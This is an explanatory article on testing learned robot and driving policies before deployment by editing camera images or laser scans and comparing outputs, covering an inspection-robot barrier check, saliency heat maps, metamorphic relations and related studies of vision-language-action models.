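# Testing a learned robot policy before deployment by editing what its sensors see

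## What an edited-input check tests

An edited-input check tests a robot's steering software before the robot is deployed. A tester changes one thing in a camera image or laser scan the robot has recorded, then compares the software's output on the edited version with its output on the original.

Suppose a wheeled robot reaches a barrier across a passage, and its software correctly predicts that it will not go through. An operator paints over the barrier in the camera image with the colour of the floor and runs the software again. If the software now predicts that the robot will drive on, its earlier prediction depended on the pixels showing the barrier. If the prediction doesn't change, something else in the input was enough to produce it, and the operator has a reason to find out what. *Semi-supervised Learning From Demonstration Through Program Synthesis* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020)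 describes this procedure for a simulated inspection robot that made a U-turn at the barrier.

A learned policy is a function, trained from data, that maps what a robot senses to the action it takes, so no programmer wrote a rule about barriers. In learning from demonstration, a common way to train a policy, a person drives the robot by remote control while the system records the sensor data and the person's actions. Engineers then train a neural network to reproduce the recorded actions from the sensor data. A behavioural model is similar, but it predicts what the robot will do next, such as where it will be in a few seconds. A controller can drive the robot to those predicted positions, so a behavioural model may also be used to steer. Many newer policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which extend a model of images and text to output robot actions or trajectories.

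### Why a good score is not enough

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its accuracy on recordings they kept out of training, but those recordings come from the same source as the training data. Suppose every barrier in the demonstrations stood on a strip of yellow floor marking. A model that responds to the marking and a model that responds to the barrier will make identical predictions on every recorded image, including the held-out ones, so their scores will be equal. Their predictions will differ when someone puts a barrier on bare floor.

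Early work on language models showed that a model can score well on a standard test and still get many simple sentences wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined two models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Their accuracies on a standard test were 92.7% and 94.8%. On simple sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", their error rates were 74.0% and 30.2%, respectively.

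Robot policies show the same gap. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters simulated robot-arm tasks, includes a task in which the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the bottle was removed, the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle usually stood. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) offers an explanation of why training doesn't correct such habits. The instruction alone can draw the arm toward a familiar place, and as long as the object keeps appearing there, the task succeeds whether or not the policy has located the object in the image. A failure of this kind doesn't prove that the policy lacks the skill, since a method that left the policy's parameters unchanged raised success on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

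### The check, stated formally

Here f is the learned policy or behavioural model, x is the recorded input and x′ is the edited input. Before the run, the tester writes down an expectation of how f(x) and f(x′) should differ. The tester then computes both outputs and measures the difference between them, the response.

After a must-not-change edit, a sensible policy acts as before, so its response should stay within the noise floor, which is the response seen when nothing relevant has changed. After a must-change edit, a sensible policy acts differently, so its response should exceed the noise floor and be in the right direction. For example, if the edit removes a barrier and the policy swerves into the wall, it fails the check no matter how large the swerve is.

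In an invented example, the model predicts that the robot will end up one metre behind its present position when the barrier is in the image, and three metres ahead when the barrier is erased. The response to the edit is therefore four metres forward. The tester also makes some null edits, which go through the same editing tool but change nothing that should matter. These edits and repeated runs shift the end point by at most 0.1 metres, which is the noise floor, so the response is forty times as large. Moving a box that stands well out of the robot's way should also shift the end point by no more than 0.1 metres.

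Ribeiro and colleagues call the corresponding tests for text "directional expectation" and "invariance" tests, and trace both to software engineering. Each compares two outputs of one model, so the tester needs no correct answer for either input. This is useful in robotics, where there is no record of what a good driver did in a scene that never existed. The tests found faults in a commercial model from Google. When the team changed only a place name in tweets about airlines, the model's prediction changed in 20.8% of cases. When they added an insult, the tweet's positivity score rose by more than the allowed margin of 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

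A policy has to show both sensitivity (its output changes when it should) and invariance (its output stays the same when it should). A test set with only one kind of edit is easy to pass. A policy that always outputs "stop" will pass every must-not-change edit, and a policy that reacts sharply to any altered pixel will exceed the noise floor on every must-change edit.

Deciding which expectation applies takes care, particularly for removals, because the right output depends on the whole scene. In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) used a driving model that outputs "Go" or "Stop". Given a video in which the car stops, they removed one road user at a time and picked out the one whose removal most raised the model's confidence in "Go". They also described a car waiting behind another car at a red light. If the car in front is erased, the right answer is still "Stop" because the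 light is red, so an unchanged output is not evidence that the model overlooked that car.

Scenes where the driver was already going are simpler, because removing a pedestrian from the pavement gives the driver no reason to stop. Li and colleagues used this principle to make extra training examples. Their full model's accuracy in locating the object responsible for a stop or detour rose from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles and from 24.7% to 39.8% for parked ones. In congestion, it rose only from 79.7% to 81.0%.

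The notation f(x) also hides the choice of which inputs to edit and which to hold fixed, since few policies take only a single image. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) splits a driving model's input into camera images, the car's recent motion, and text. The test removes from the images an object that the model's own written reasoning had named as relevant, then reruns the model with the same motion and text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) similarly swaps a driving planner's front-camera image and reruns the planner with past state and intent held fixed.

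Holding the other inputs fixed lets the tester attribute any change in output to the edit. But if a car was braking for a pedestrian, its motion history still shows the braking after the pedestrian is edited out of the picture, and a model could keep slowing because of the history alone. A small response is also hard to interpret without a scale. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* provides one by blanking the cameras completely and reporting each response relative to the response this produces.

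### What "counterfactual" means here

Researchers often call x′ a counterfactual input. The check supports only the claim that the model's output would have been different had these pixels been different. The term can be misread because a counterfactual is ordinarily a claim about the world, for example that the robot would have reached the far room had the barrier not been there.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this distinction a formal basis by separating an object's true features from the numbers fed to the algorithm. Normally the features determine the numbers, so a green barrier in the passage produces green pixels in the image. An edit breaks that link by setting the numbers directly, which causal theory calls an intervention and writes as do(X = x). Because a computer program's inputs cause its output by construction,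 the tester doesn't need a theory of how barriers, corridors and operators affect one another.

In one of their examples, a function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each value occurs half the time. Let x₁ stand for the barrier and x₂ for the yellow floor marking. In the data, the average output is 1 when the marking is present and 0 when it is absent, so the marking seems to matter. The Shapley value, a standard scheme for dividing an output among the inputs, gives the marking a share of x₁/2 − 1/4 when computed from these observed averages, and that is never zero. But if a tester sets the marking by hand and lets the barrier vary as it usually does, the average output is 1/2 with or without the marking, so the marking has no effect. The pair that would settle the question for a single image, a marking without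 a barrier, never occurs in the recordings. This is why accuracy could not settle it, and why testers have to worry about showing a model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Editing an input can change a model's prediction even when the same change in the world would not affect the outcome. A model fitted to records of ice-cream sales and drownings will predict more drownings when someone raises the sales figure, although selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and proves when the two effects match. The data must reflect the real causal structure, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, the inputs must include every direct cause of the outcome, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. If a cause is missing and no input is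 linked to it closely enough to stand in for it, the change in the model's prediction cannot be interpreted as a causal effect at all. Recorded demonstrations will often fail to meet these conditions. For example, the driver may have turned back because of a radio call that isn't among the model's inputs.

Smith and Ramamoorthy write that the operator can "causally infer that the barrier is responsible for the original behaviour". This is sound as a claim about the model's prediction, but it would be a guess about why the human demonstrator turned round. They acknowledge this limit for a related analysis of human driving.

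Even the claim about the model assumes that the edit removed the barrier and changed nothing else. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects from road images by photorealistic inpainting, in which software fills the hole with plausible background. It avoids black patches and blur because the model might respond to the patch or blur itself. Inpainting makes a response to the edit less likely but doesn't rule it out, and null edits are the control.

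Predicting how the world would have looked after a different action requires much more complex methods than testing how a policy responds to an edited image. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a method for predicting what a car's camera would have filmed had the car taken another path. The method estimates the distance to every pixel, turns the pixels into coloured points in space, projects them into the view from the camera's new position, and uses a generative model to fill in what the real camera didn't capture. An edited-input check changes the image and observes the policy's action, so the tester needs only the policy and an editing tool.

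### Related tests that ask something else

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another score had those values been different and all else the same. Ideally the values change as little as possible. A bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000, for instance, and would have granted it at £45,000. Finding such a statement takes a search. One picks a desired output y′ and looks for the x′ that minimises

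λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where the first term penalises missing the desired output, d measures how far x′ has moved from x, and λ goes up until the output is close enough. The search starts from an output and looks for an input. In an edited-input check a person picks the input and waits to see the output.

The result depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Using a model of law students' grades, Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give an average predicted score to a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to valid values, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4. With a distance scaled to the spread of each variable, it left the grade-point average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged is not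 evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. A search that never alters the barrier therefore does not show that the model ignores it, but erasing the barrier tests this directly.

Random noise tests add small disturbances to the input and check that the output stays nearly the same. They measure only invariance, so a policy whose output does not depend on obstacles could easily pass. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, contrast this conventional idea of robustness with changes that are meaningful in the task, such as a different arrangement of obstacles.

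An imperceptible adversarial perturbation is a computed change, barely visible to a person, that makes a model give a very different output. Wachter and colleagues regard it as mathematically the same thing as a counterfactual explanation, given the right distance function. In practice, the usual methods change many pixels slightly, and the resulting images seem to fall just outside the range of real ones. A person would see no difference between the two pictures, so the model's output shouldn't change. This kind of robot test instead uses edits that a person can see and name.

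### Fixed inputs and live runs

Erasing a barrier from a stored image and recording the model's prediction is an open-loop test, meaning the inputs are fixed in advance, so the model's actions don't affect them. In a closed-loop test, run on a robot or in a simulator, each action changes the next input. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses an open-loop test that edits instructions instead of images. At each recorded step of a successful run, it computes what a robot-arm policy would have done with different wording, without executing any of those actions. Comparing outputs at identical moments makes the cause of a difference easy to identify, but it doesn't show how small errors compound once the robot is moving.

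## The 2020 inspection-robot check, step by step

The barrier check was an open-loop test, but the model under test also steered the robot. The robot was a simulated Husky, an unmanned ground vehicle, on a digital twin (a computer copy) of an oil rig. Smith and Ramamoorthy chose this setting because rigs are hazardous and conditions on them change. Operators may need to teach an inspection robot a new task quickly, and driving it through the task is easier than writing a program.

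### How the robot learned its rounds

An operator drove the simulated Husky remotely, using the view from its on-board camera and four commands: forwards, backwards, rotate left and rotate right. The operator had to visit four areas of the platform in order, return to the first, and then repeat the circuit in the opposite direction. Ten times a second, the system stored the robot's position, the operator's command, and images from the on-board camera and an overhead camera covering the whole scene.

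The model receives a 100-by-100-pixel square of the overhead camera's image, centred on the robot, along with the robot's horizontal and vertical velocity and its rate of turn. Smith and Ramamoorthy cropped the image so that the model would react to nearby obstacles and not depend on the layout of the whole platform. An obstacle outside the square can't affect the prediction, so edits made there can't be used to test the model.

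The model outputs ten numbers that give the robot's future positions. Smith and Ramamoorthy list only four times, at 1, 2, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, which would account for eight numbers. Their companion paper on the same inspection task describes five pairs of coordinates at one-second intervals, so the list probably omits the 4-second position by mistake. An operator can plot the positions as dots on the image to see the robot's predicted path.

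Each segment of the route, such as the stretch from area 1 to area 2, has its own network. An algorithm worked out from the recordings which places the operator had been heading for, then cut the recordings at those places. An operator might drive down the same hall in two demonstrations and turn different ways at the end, and a single network would then have to learn two correct outputs for the same input. The basic circuit has four segments in each direction, so it needs eight networks, and checking one doesn't test the other seven.

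The training set consisted of five demonstrations with about 11,000 input-output pairs. If every recorded moment became one pair, the demonstrations total about 18 minutes of driving.

The network predicts a future position, and a PID controller, a standard feedback controller, moves the robot towards it. This repeats until the robot reaches the end of the segment, and then the next network takes over. If the network makes a bad prediction on an edited image, the same view during a run would therefore send the robot the wrong way.

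### Editing the barrier

Before running the check, Smith and Ramamoorthy trained the model on extra demonstrations in which obstacles blocked the robot's path and the operator had to find another route or give up. Without suitable demonstrations, the model may not learn a response to obstacles that the check can test. In the companion paper, a controller trained only on obstacle-free scenes did not respond to obstacles.

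In the test scene, a green barrier closes the passage. The operator had made a U-turn whenever this happened, and the model's predicted positions also curved back. After the operator erased the barrier from the sensor data by hand, the predicted positions continued along the passage. Other edits placed obstacles at various points in front of the robot, and the model predicted a new set of positions for each.

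Smith and Ramamoorthy describe the original attempt as a move from left to right, but write that without the barrier the robot can continue "to the left". This is presumably a slip. The direction matters because a model that reversed after the barrier disappeared would have failed.

Testing each edit takes one run of the network, and nobody has to move a real barrier across a rig. Painting the edits was easy because an overhead camera sees a fairly uniform floor. For other views, Smith and Ramamoorthy suggest inpainting.

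The paper proposes two uses for the check. The first is to test, before deployment, how sensitive the system is to where obstacles are. An operator can move an obstacle step by step across the image and see where the predicted path changes. If the path bends away only when the obstacle is almost touching the robot, the operator has found a problem without risking a collision.

The other use is to find a change to the scene that would let the robot pass. If the robot has failed to reach an area, the operator tries different layouts in the image until the predicted path goes through, and then someone moves the real obstacles to match. The operator searches for the layout by hand here, but the companion paper describes a network trained to propose such edits.

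A sensitivity test only measures what the model predicts, so running the model is enough. Using the model to find a passable layout also requires the prediction to be correct, since moving a barrier helps only if the robot can get through the new gap. The prediction covers only the next five seconds, so it may show that the robot would clear the barrier, but not that it would reach an area several turns away.

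### Sliding a patch across the image

Smith and Ramamoorthy also describe a companion test that needs no decision about what to edit. They cover part of the image with a black patch the size of the robot, run the model, and record how far the prediction moves. Then they shift the patch by half its width and repeat until they have covered the whole image. If x is the original image and x_p is the image with the patch at position p, the response is

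H(p) = ‖f(x_p) − f(x)‖

which is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two predictions. If the patch were 10 pixels wide, for example, it would move 5 pixels at a time and take 19 positions in each of 19 rows, for 361 runs of the model.

These distances, plotted over the image, form a heat map, also called a saliency map, that is brightest where the patch had most effect. Smith and Ramamoorthy normalise the map, locate the objects in the image, and keep those that coincide with values above 0.8. Finally, they drop any object that the on-board camera can't see, since the operator would not have seen it either. The result is a picture of the robot's surroundings with white squares around the objects that supposedly influenced the prediction.

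The threshold of 0.8 is a weak point. Smith and Ramamoorthy tried several values and kept the one that best picked out objects. They report that with lower values, the map also included patches of the image that did not correspond to any object. But a tester might need to see those patches. If the model had learned to turn at a yellow floor marking instead of at the barrier, the marking would light up on the heat map, but the object filter would then remove it, so the final picture would not show that the model relies on the background.

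Dividing each map by its own largest value also hides how far the prediction moved. If covering the barrier with the patch shifts one model's prediction by four metres and another's by four centimetres, both normalised maps will peak at 1 and the models will appear equally responsive. Comparing the raw distances with a noise floor would distinguish them.

In a recent version of the patch test, the main result is how the model responds to the background. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this version to π0.5, a VLA model that controls robot arms, in *Embodied Interpretability*. They generated 100 masks for each moment, each replacing a random selection of image regions with a blurred copy, and computed the squared change in the predicted action for every mask. A region's score is roughly the average change over the masks that covered it. Covering each region separately would take 768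 runs, because the model has three camera views with 256 regions each. Scoring one moment takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single prediction, so the method suits offline checks.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate what share of the highest-scoring regions falls on things that play no part in the task, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. Across 41 simulated tasks, success rates tended to be lower when this share was larger, with a correlation of −0.77. That is encouraging for patch tests, but it is the strongest correlation from the five cut-offs they tried for "highest-scoring". The model had also trained on some of the tasks but not on the other 23, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

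The 2020 paper acknowledges that the method assumes one best action at each moment. An obstacle in the middle of a passage breaks this assumption, since a robot can sensibly pass on either side. The method also needs labels showing which regions are irrelevant. A simulator supplies these labels exactly, but with a real camera they have to come from image-recognition software, which makes mistakes.

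### What whole-object edits reveal

A barrier that closes a passage is probably wider than the robot, so a robot-sized patch will leave part of it visible. If any visible piece of the barrier is enough to make the model predict a U-turn, the prediction will hardly change wherever the patch is placed. The heat map will then be dim over the barrier, even though the prediction depends on it. Erasing the entire barrier reveals this dependence.

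The model may also respond to the patch itself, because a robot-sized black square in the middle of an open passage looks rather like an obstacle when seen from above.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) demonstrates a related problem in image classifiers. Blacking out part of an image pushed their outputs towards unrelated classes and interfered with their use of the parts still visible. As a result, explanations from LIME, a common method that hides parts of an input to find out which ones matter, became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Nobody has measured how large this effect is in the inspection robot's model, but there is reason to expect it because the check also uses a black patch.

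A black cover leaves the problem in place even if it hides the whole object. Li and colleagues removed road users by setting the pixels to zero, although they used a type of network layer originally designed for inpainting. The barrier check avoids the black shape because the operator can paint with the floor's colour.

Heat maps also don't show the direction of a response. Two patches can produce the same distance, and so the same brightness, even if one makes the model predict a crash into the wall and the other makes it predict a clear run. In the barrier check, the operator sees the new path itself and can also add or move obstacles, while a patch can only hide what is already there.

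In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked objects and parts of the robot throughout simulated runs with robot arms and recorded how often the robot still completed its task. Replacing the target object with background lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 76.45 percentage points. The same edit lowered the success rate of OpenVLA, another VLA model, by 47.75 points, but replacing the whole robot with background lowered it by 69.42, so OpenVLA evidently depended heavily on seeing the robot. Hiding the gripper greatly reduced π0.5's success rate, while hiding the rest of the robot and leaving the gripper visible reduced it much less. The results need little interpretation because each mask tracked a specific object or part of the robot. They also come from closed-loop runs, so they measure failed tasks and not just a shift in one prediction.

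People who look at a heat map have to interpret it themselves, and they often get it wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents that play Atari games, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

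Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The heat map was bright around the gap, which fits the popular belief that agents learn to aim for it. The team used an editable version of the game to move the bricks sideways and redraw the screen. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the bright area should have followed the gap with about the same intensity. Instead, its intensity depended heavily on where the gap was.

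Their test with Amidar, a maze game, is closer to the barrier check because it measured how well the agent played. The heat map highlighted the on-screen score almost throughout. The team altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by fixing it at one value or by changing it to a random number every few steps. The heat map followed nearly the same pattern each time, but the agent's performance varied and was worst when the displayed score changed erratically. The correlations between changes in the map and changes in performance ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. Someone looking only at the heat map could not have predicted which alterations would harm performance.

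The Breakout result is weaker evidence than it may appear because the team measured the heat map and not the agent's play. The result counts against that reading of the map but doesn't settle whether the agent aims at gaps. The team recommends using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by intervention. A tester of the inspection robot could work in the same order, first sliding a patch over the image to find places that seem to matter, including places with no object, and then erasing or moving whatever is there.

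Atrey and colleagues also distinguish changes to pixels alone from changes to the state of the game. A black patch changes only pixels, because no arrangement of the rig would produce it. Cleanly erasing a barrier is also a pixel edit, but the result resembles what the camera would show if someone had taken the barrier away. Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which alter other relevant things along with the intended one. For example, an operator who paints over both the barrier and the yellow marking beneath it can't tell which of the two the model was using.

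### How strong the 2020 evidence is

Smith and Ramamoorthy present the check as a feature of a larger system and support it with pictures of a few edits to one scene. They don't report how many edits the operator tried or how many gave sensible predictions. They also give no distances for the responses and no rule for deciding whether a prediction passes, so readers have to judge the dots by eye.

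For the erased barrier this is tolerable, because the passage is clear and the robot should go on. The images with added obstacles are harder to judge, because the robot might reasonably pass on either side or turn back. *DROID* (2021), which looks for the road user that made a driver react, faces a similar difficulty. Even when the cause of a stop is known, it is unclear what the driver would do if it were removed, so the method does not assume that the driver would go.

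The edits were also close to scenes from training. The demonstrations included passages blocked by obstacles and one layout with no obstacles, so an image with the barrier erased looks much like the network's training images. The correct prediction shows that the model can distinguish a blocked passage from an open one, but gives little information about how it would respond to an object that appears in no demonstration, such as a fallen pipe or a coil of hose.

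Smith and Ramamoorthy warn that using a controller outside its training domain "generates undefined behaviour". Their example is about the robot's position, where the network for the segment from area 2 to area 1 works only if the robot starts from area 2. The same limit should apply to unfamiliar images, which makes unusual edits difficult to interpret. A strange prediction may come from the oddness of the edited image rather than anything the robot would meet on the rig. A sensible prediction on one unfamiliar object is also poor evidence of how the network will handle another.

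Smith and Ramamoorthy also describe changes only to the image, so the model presumably still received the recorded velocities. If the robot had already begun to turn, those velocities would have made the model more likely to predict a U-turn even without the barrier, though in the pictured case the prediction changed anyway.

The whole check ran in simulation. The networks drove the simulated Husky around a layout whose demonstrations they had not trained on, while an earlier method, which headed straight from goal to goal, failed at an obstacle. This is useful evidence that the models could steer, but it comes from one layout and did not involve edited images.

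Smith and Ramamoorthy do not report two comparisons that would have made the test much stronger with little extra work in the simulator. They could have deleted the barrier from the digital rig, taken a new overhead image and compared the model's prediction on it with the prediction on the painted image. They could then have let the robot drive on to see whether it followed the predicted path.

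## Choosing the edits and writing down the expected response first

The check can find only the faults that the tester's chosen edits expose. To get stronger evidence than the few hand-painted edits of 2020 provided, the tester needs to use several kinds of edit and write down the expected response to each before running the model.

### Five kinds of edit

Removing the obstacle that seems to cause an action, as with the erased barrier, tests whether the action depends on it. But this requires a recording in which the robot met an obstacle, so it gives little information about places where the robot never met one.

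The tester can fill that gap by taking a recording of an open passage and drawing a barrier across it just past a corner, where none stood during the demonstrations.

The sensitivity test from the 2020 paper, which moves an obstacle along or across the path in small steps, is most useful when the tester compares the obstacle position at which the action changes with the robot's physical limits. Suppose a robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, but its predicted path first bends when the barrier is 0.5 metres away. A single edit with the barrier at 0.4 metres would produce a clear response that the tester might count as a pass, but the real robot would hit the barrier.

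Adding an object well off the robot's path, such as a toolbox in a side bay, tests whether the policy ignores things that shouldn't affect it.

Changing an obstacle's colour or texture while keeping its position and outline tests whether the policy responds to the obstacle or only to its usual appearance. If every barrier in the demonstrations was green, the robot should still turn back at a grey one.

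### Why the expectation comes first

After seeing the output, a tester can find a reason for almost any path. If the edit puts a box in the middle of a passage, a U-turn looks cautious, but a swerve or a stop would have looked sensible too, and a test that no output could fail gives no information. Writing down the expected response first also exposes edits for which the tester has no expectation. These may still be worth running, but they shouldn't count towards a pass.

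Even before the test, the tester has no known correct action to write down. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way to decide whether an output is correct. *DeepTest* (2017), an early test of steering networks, points out that a detailed specification for a self-driving car would amount to recreating a human driver's logic. The tester can avoid the problem by comparing two outputs, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for text. This is called metamorphic testing, and the expected relationship between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

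For the barrier scene, let g(x) be the distance in metres from the robot's present position forward to its last predicted position, with negative values for positions behind it. Let τ be the tolerance, which depends on the noise floor. If x′ is the image with the barrier erased, the prediction should change in a given direction:

g(x′) − g(x) ≥ m

where m is the smallest change that counts, say 2 metres. If x′ has a toolbox added in a side bay, the prediction should not change beyond the tolerance:

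‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ τ

If the tester draws a barrier across an open passage at shrinking distances d₁ > d₂ > d₃ and so on, the predicted progress should not increase as the barrier nears:

g(x at dₖ₊₁) ≤ g(x at dₖ) + τ

This last relation is called monotone. In a made-up example, the barrier is placed at 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres, and the model predicts progress of 3.0, 2.4, −0.8 and 1.9 metres. The first three values are sensible, but the last would take the robot through the barrier, which is only 1 metre away. A tester who tried only the 2-metre position would have missed this. A model that always gives the same output also satisfies the monotone relation, so moving the barrier in steps can't replace edits that should change the output.

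Many expectations hold only in certain states. *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn traffic rules into relations for driving models. One relation required the car to slow down when the edit added a 50 km/h sign, but an expert objected that a car already driving below 50 km/h has no reason to slow. Another required the car to keep its speed when a green light appeared, which is wrong if the car is standing still. AutoMT therefore tries to choose only recordings in which the expectation makes sense. A tester working by hand can write the condition next to the edit.

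The expected response also depends on the size of the edit. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists a relation under which a car avoiding an obstacle should steer the same way after the obstacle grows or shrinks. This is reasonable for small changes, but the car should swerve wider if the obstacle becomes much wider.

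### Laser points that made obstacles disappear

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) applied this kind of test to laser scans. They tested the part of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, that finds obstacles in a scan. Apollo uses a map to discard laser points outside the region where the car can drive, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another step draws a box around each one.

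Because the software is supposed to discard points outside the driving region, a few extra points there shouldn't make an obstacle inside it disappear. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original scan and O′ the set found in the edited one, every obstacle in O should also be in O′:

O ⊆ O′

Zhou and Sun drew 1,000 scans at random from data that Baidu had recorded in real scenes. They scattered 10 extra points outside the driving region of each scan, ran the software on both versions, and then repeated the test with 100 and with 1,000 extra points. The number of detected obstacles fell in 2.7% of the pairs with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000. A scan normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest edit added less than 1%. In one scan, adding 10 points removed a pedestrian from the output, and in another, adding 1,000 points removed three cars.

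The counts are approximate. For convenience, Zhou and Sun compared the number of obstacles instead of matching them one by one, so they would have missed any case in which a real obstacle vanished and a false one appeared elsewhere. They may also have counted harmless cases in which the software dropped a false detection. They ran each version of a scan only once, so the amount of random variation between runs is unknown. It could account for some of the 2.7%, but not for the twelvefold rise in the rate as the number of points grew.

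Baidu's team confirmed the error and suggested further training on altered data. The result applies to software from early 2018. It covers only detection, so it doesn't show whether the car would have steered differently. The method remains more useful than the result because it found the fault without anyone labelling obstacles by hand.

The same article describes a drone test in which the expectation failed because of the edit. Testers rotated the objects in a simulated scene and expected the drone to behave as before. But they had not rotated the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The test revealed a real weakness in the drone's vision, though not the one the testers had written down.

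### Recent tests of robot arms and driving models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five VLA models on two simulated robots. They started from 1,864 runs in which the robot had completed its task, changed each one in five ways, and compared the gripper's new path with the original. The changes were a synonym in the instruction, an extra object, different lighting, an instruction not to do the task, and a new position for the target. The runs were closed-loop simulations, but the same metamorphic relations can be used with edited images.

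With a tolerance of 0.2 metres between paths, 6,286 of the 9,320 new runs failed. Of these, 1,776 failed only the usual check of whether the robot completed the task, 1,991 violated only the relations, and 2,519 failed both. Many of the faults that only the relations caught were in how the arm moved, such as jerky corrections, needless detours and collisions.

The totals depend heavily on the tolerance. The relations alone detected 3,527 failures at 0.1 metres, but only 882 at 0.3 metres. The team had set the tolerances near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, which made many violations at the strictest setting almost inevitable. Comparing the kinds of change is more informative. Even at the loosest tolerance, adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

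Some of those violations may have been sensible behaviour. Valle and colleagues placed the extra object 0.1 metres from the target, where a gripper might reasonably approach the target differently to avoid touching the object. A tester who writes "no change" as the expected response to an object that close risks recording a cautious movement as a fault.

Their relation for a moved target has a different weakness. If the target moves by Δp and D is the distance between the old and new gripper paths, the relation requires

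α‖Δp‖ ≤ D ≤ β‖Δp‖

where α and β set the smallest and largest acceptable ratio. This catches an arm that ignores the move and an arm that overreacts to it. But D has no direction, so an arm that moved the right distance the wrong way would pass. The directional relation for the barrier avoids this by using a signed distance.

Liang and colleagues checked their relations against human judgement. They tested six driving models on edited footage from Germany and California, then showed 15 licensed drivers 118 pairs of original and edited clips with the models' predicted motion. The drivers' judgement agreed with the result of applying the relation in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8%, the model violated the relation but the drivers found its motion reasonable, as when a model kept its speed after the edit added snow. In the remaining 19%, the drivers saw a fault in motion that satisfied the relation.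 The drivers also agreed only loosely with one another, so no relation could have matched all of them.

### Who decides what is sensible

A relation compares the model's outputs with each other, so two wrong outputs can satisfy it. Suppose the demonstrator always passed obstacles with 10 centimetres to spare, when the site rules require 30, and the trained model does the same. Whenever the tester moves an obstacle, the predicted path shifts as expected, so the model passes every test despite being unsafe. The tester should therefore check that the original output is acceptable before editing anything. Some expectations should also come from outside the demonstrations, such as from the robot's width, its stopping distance or the site rules.

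In *AutoMT*, one driving model slowed down when an edit added a red light. This satisfied the relation "slow down", but the drivers expected a complete stop, so the relation was too weak to expose the model's failure to stop. Liang and colleagues explain that such models rarely output zero speed because of biases in the recorded data used to train them.

The final version of the test in *DeepTest* compares the model's steering angle on an altered image with the angle the human driver chose for the original, and allows errors up to a set multiple of the model's usual error. This catches a model that departs from the driver's steering when the image is blurred or foggy, but because the test treats the driver's steering as correct, it can't detect when the driver steered badly.

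Sometimes the right expectation depends on what a particular user wants. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that saw only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory and is told to fetch a mug in a home where the mug is glass. If the user considers the glass object a mug, the robot should behave as before, but if the user considers it a cup, the robot should leave it alone. The same edit can therefore be must-not-change for one user and must-change for another, and the designer can't know which in advance.

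### How well people do this job

Peng and colleagues tested whether people can identify the relevant parts of a scene. In a pilot study with five people and a simulated robot arm, none did better than chance without help. Two listed too much because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too little because they had trouble imagining different scenes. When the task was to put an object on "the blue pan", they marked the colour as relevant but not the shape, since it didn't occur to them that the goal could be anything other than a pan.

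The main study collected 240 responses from 20 participants across three simulated settings. Participants saw a policy fail and tried to name the cause. In all three settings, they identified it significantly more often when they saw a counterfactual demonstration, in which the policy succeeded after the smallest sufficient change to the scene. They also had to say whether the changed property mattered to the task. When it did, they correctly said so 79% of the time.

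The gain may come partly from the procedure. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, meaning that different people saw different conditions, but they describe showing the failure first and then repeating the questions with the counterfactual. If the same people answered twice, seeing the task a second time would also have helped them. The participants also chose from a prepared list of objects and properties, which a tester working from a real camera image doesn't have.

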